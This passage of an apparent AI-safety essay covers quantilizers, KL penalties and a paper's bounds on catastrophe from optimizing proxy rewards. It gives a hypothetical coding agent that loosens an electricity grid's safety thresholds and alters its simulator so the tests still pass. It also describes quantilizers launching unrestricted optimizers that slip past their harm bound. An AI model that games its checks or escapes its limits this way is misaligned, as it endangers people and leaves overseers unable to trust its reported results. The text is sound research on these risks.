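Quantilizing complete plans restores the bound, because the system then makes a single random choice. But the factor of ten then covers the whole plan, not each decision. If a plan consists of ten independent decisions, q = 0.1 for the plan, spread evenly, corresponds to about q = 0.79 for each decision, which barely improves on imitation. KL divergence also adds up across decisions, so ten separate choices at q = 0.1 total 23 nats.

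### When the task needs a very small q

If π0 does something useful once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to do it reliably. The harm bound then allows a million times π0's expected harm, and the formula n ≈ d/(qε²) gives 10 billion comparisons for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. If the system learns to imitate people filling in a puzzle, the imitation will usually get the puzzle wrong, so a quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too. A KL penalty makes a correct solution easier to reach, but gives less assurance that the method resembles anything a person would do.

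In a reply to the LessWrong question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a commenter argues that quantilizing is fine for tasks like stacking blocks, where the 99th percentile is good enough and disasters come from the extreme top. For example, if only the top 0.01% of actions are disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster 1% of the time. Sampling only between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles would avoid these disasters. But this requires knowing where the harm lies, and a quantilizer is meant for cases where nobody knows. If the harm were in the middle of that range, cutting off the top would make a disaster slightly more likely, because the system would choose from fewer actions.

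### Removing the limit

A system that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximizer, since maximizing may be an effective way to get one. It is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, and MIRI argues that a quantilizer would seldom build a maximizer if doing so is rare under the trusted distribution, because the cap of 1/q also applies to building other systems.

This reply is less convincing when building optimizers is an ordinary part of the job. Suppose the trusted distribution describes software engineers, who launch an unrestricted optimizer in 2% of cases, and those cases get the highest proxy rewards. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then launch one in 20% of cases, and the bound doesn't limit what the new optimizer does afterwards. Gillen acknowledges that quantilizers are not always stable in this sense and suggests adding a penalty for gaining much more power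 than expected.

Developers also have a reason to weaken the limit, since a smaller q makes the system more capable. Setting q from a generalization bound at least gives them a principled reason to keep it at that value.

### Catastrophe in very large outcome spaces

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, directly connect the strength of optimization to the amount of information people provide. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software, and its proxy reward is based on the number of outages and the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass.

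An agent acting at random would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because it would rarely get even a code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues therefore define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The higher is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the true reward. The lower is the value a capable agent achieves when it maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v between the two.

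They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

(1/a) · KL(v‖u)

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is slightly above the lower baseline, and KL(v‖u) is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities v and u. The number a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome if it tries, taken for the most attainable outcome.

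With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. If each comparison gives at most one bit, people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons, about 36 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the proxy has to identify about 1/a safe outcomes for one of them to be reachable.

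Like the law of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem assumes independent rewards, which is probably too pessimistic here as well. Marklund and colleagues also analyze the case where outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The number a is then the chance of reaching the most attainable cluster. If that chance is one half, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 5. They argue that the chance could remain tiny, because similar outcomes may be attainable or unattainable together. The minimum therefore depends on how people's values generalize, which the theorem does not determine.

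A KL penalty changes the result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive number of bits, some combination of proxy and penalty strength lets a KL-penalized agent outperform the higher baseline. The proof requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Intuitively, if a proxy is even slightly correlated with the true reward, optimizing it a little increases the true reward before the proxy's errors start to matter.

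Here a limit reduces the feedback needed from possibly millions of bits to almost none. But the two theorems set different goals. The first concerns an agent that optimizes without restraint, while the second requires only some improvement over the baseline, which may be tiny. The second theorem also gives no method for finding a suitable proxy or penalty. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce, and suggest that it might instead keep learning people's preferences as it acts.
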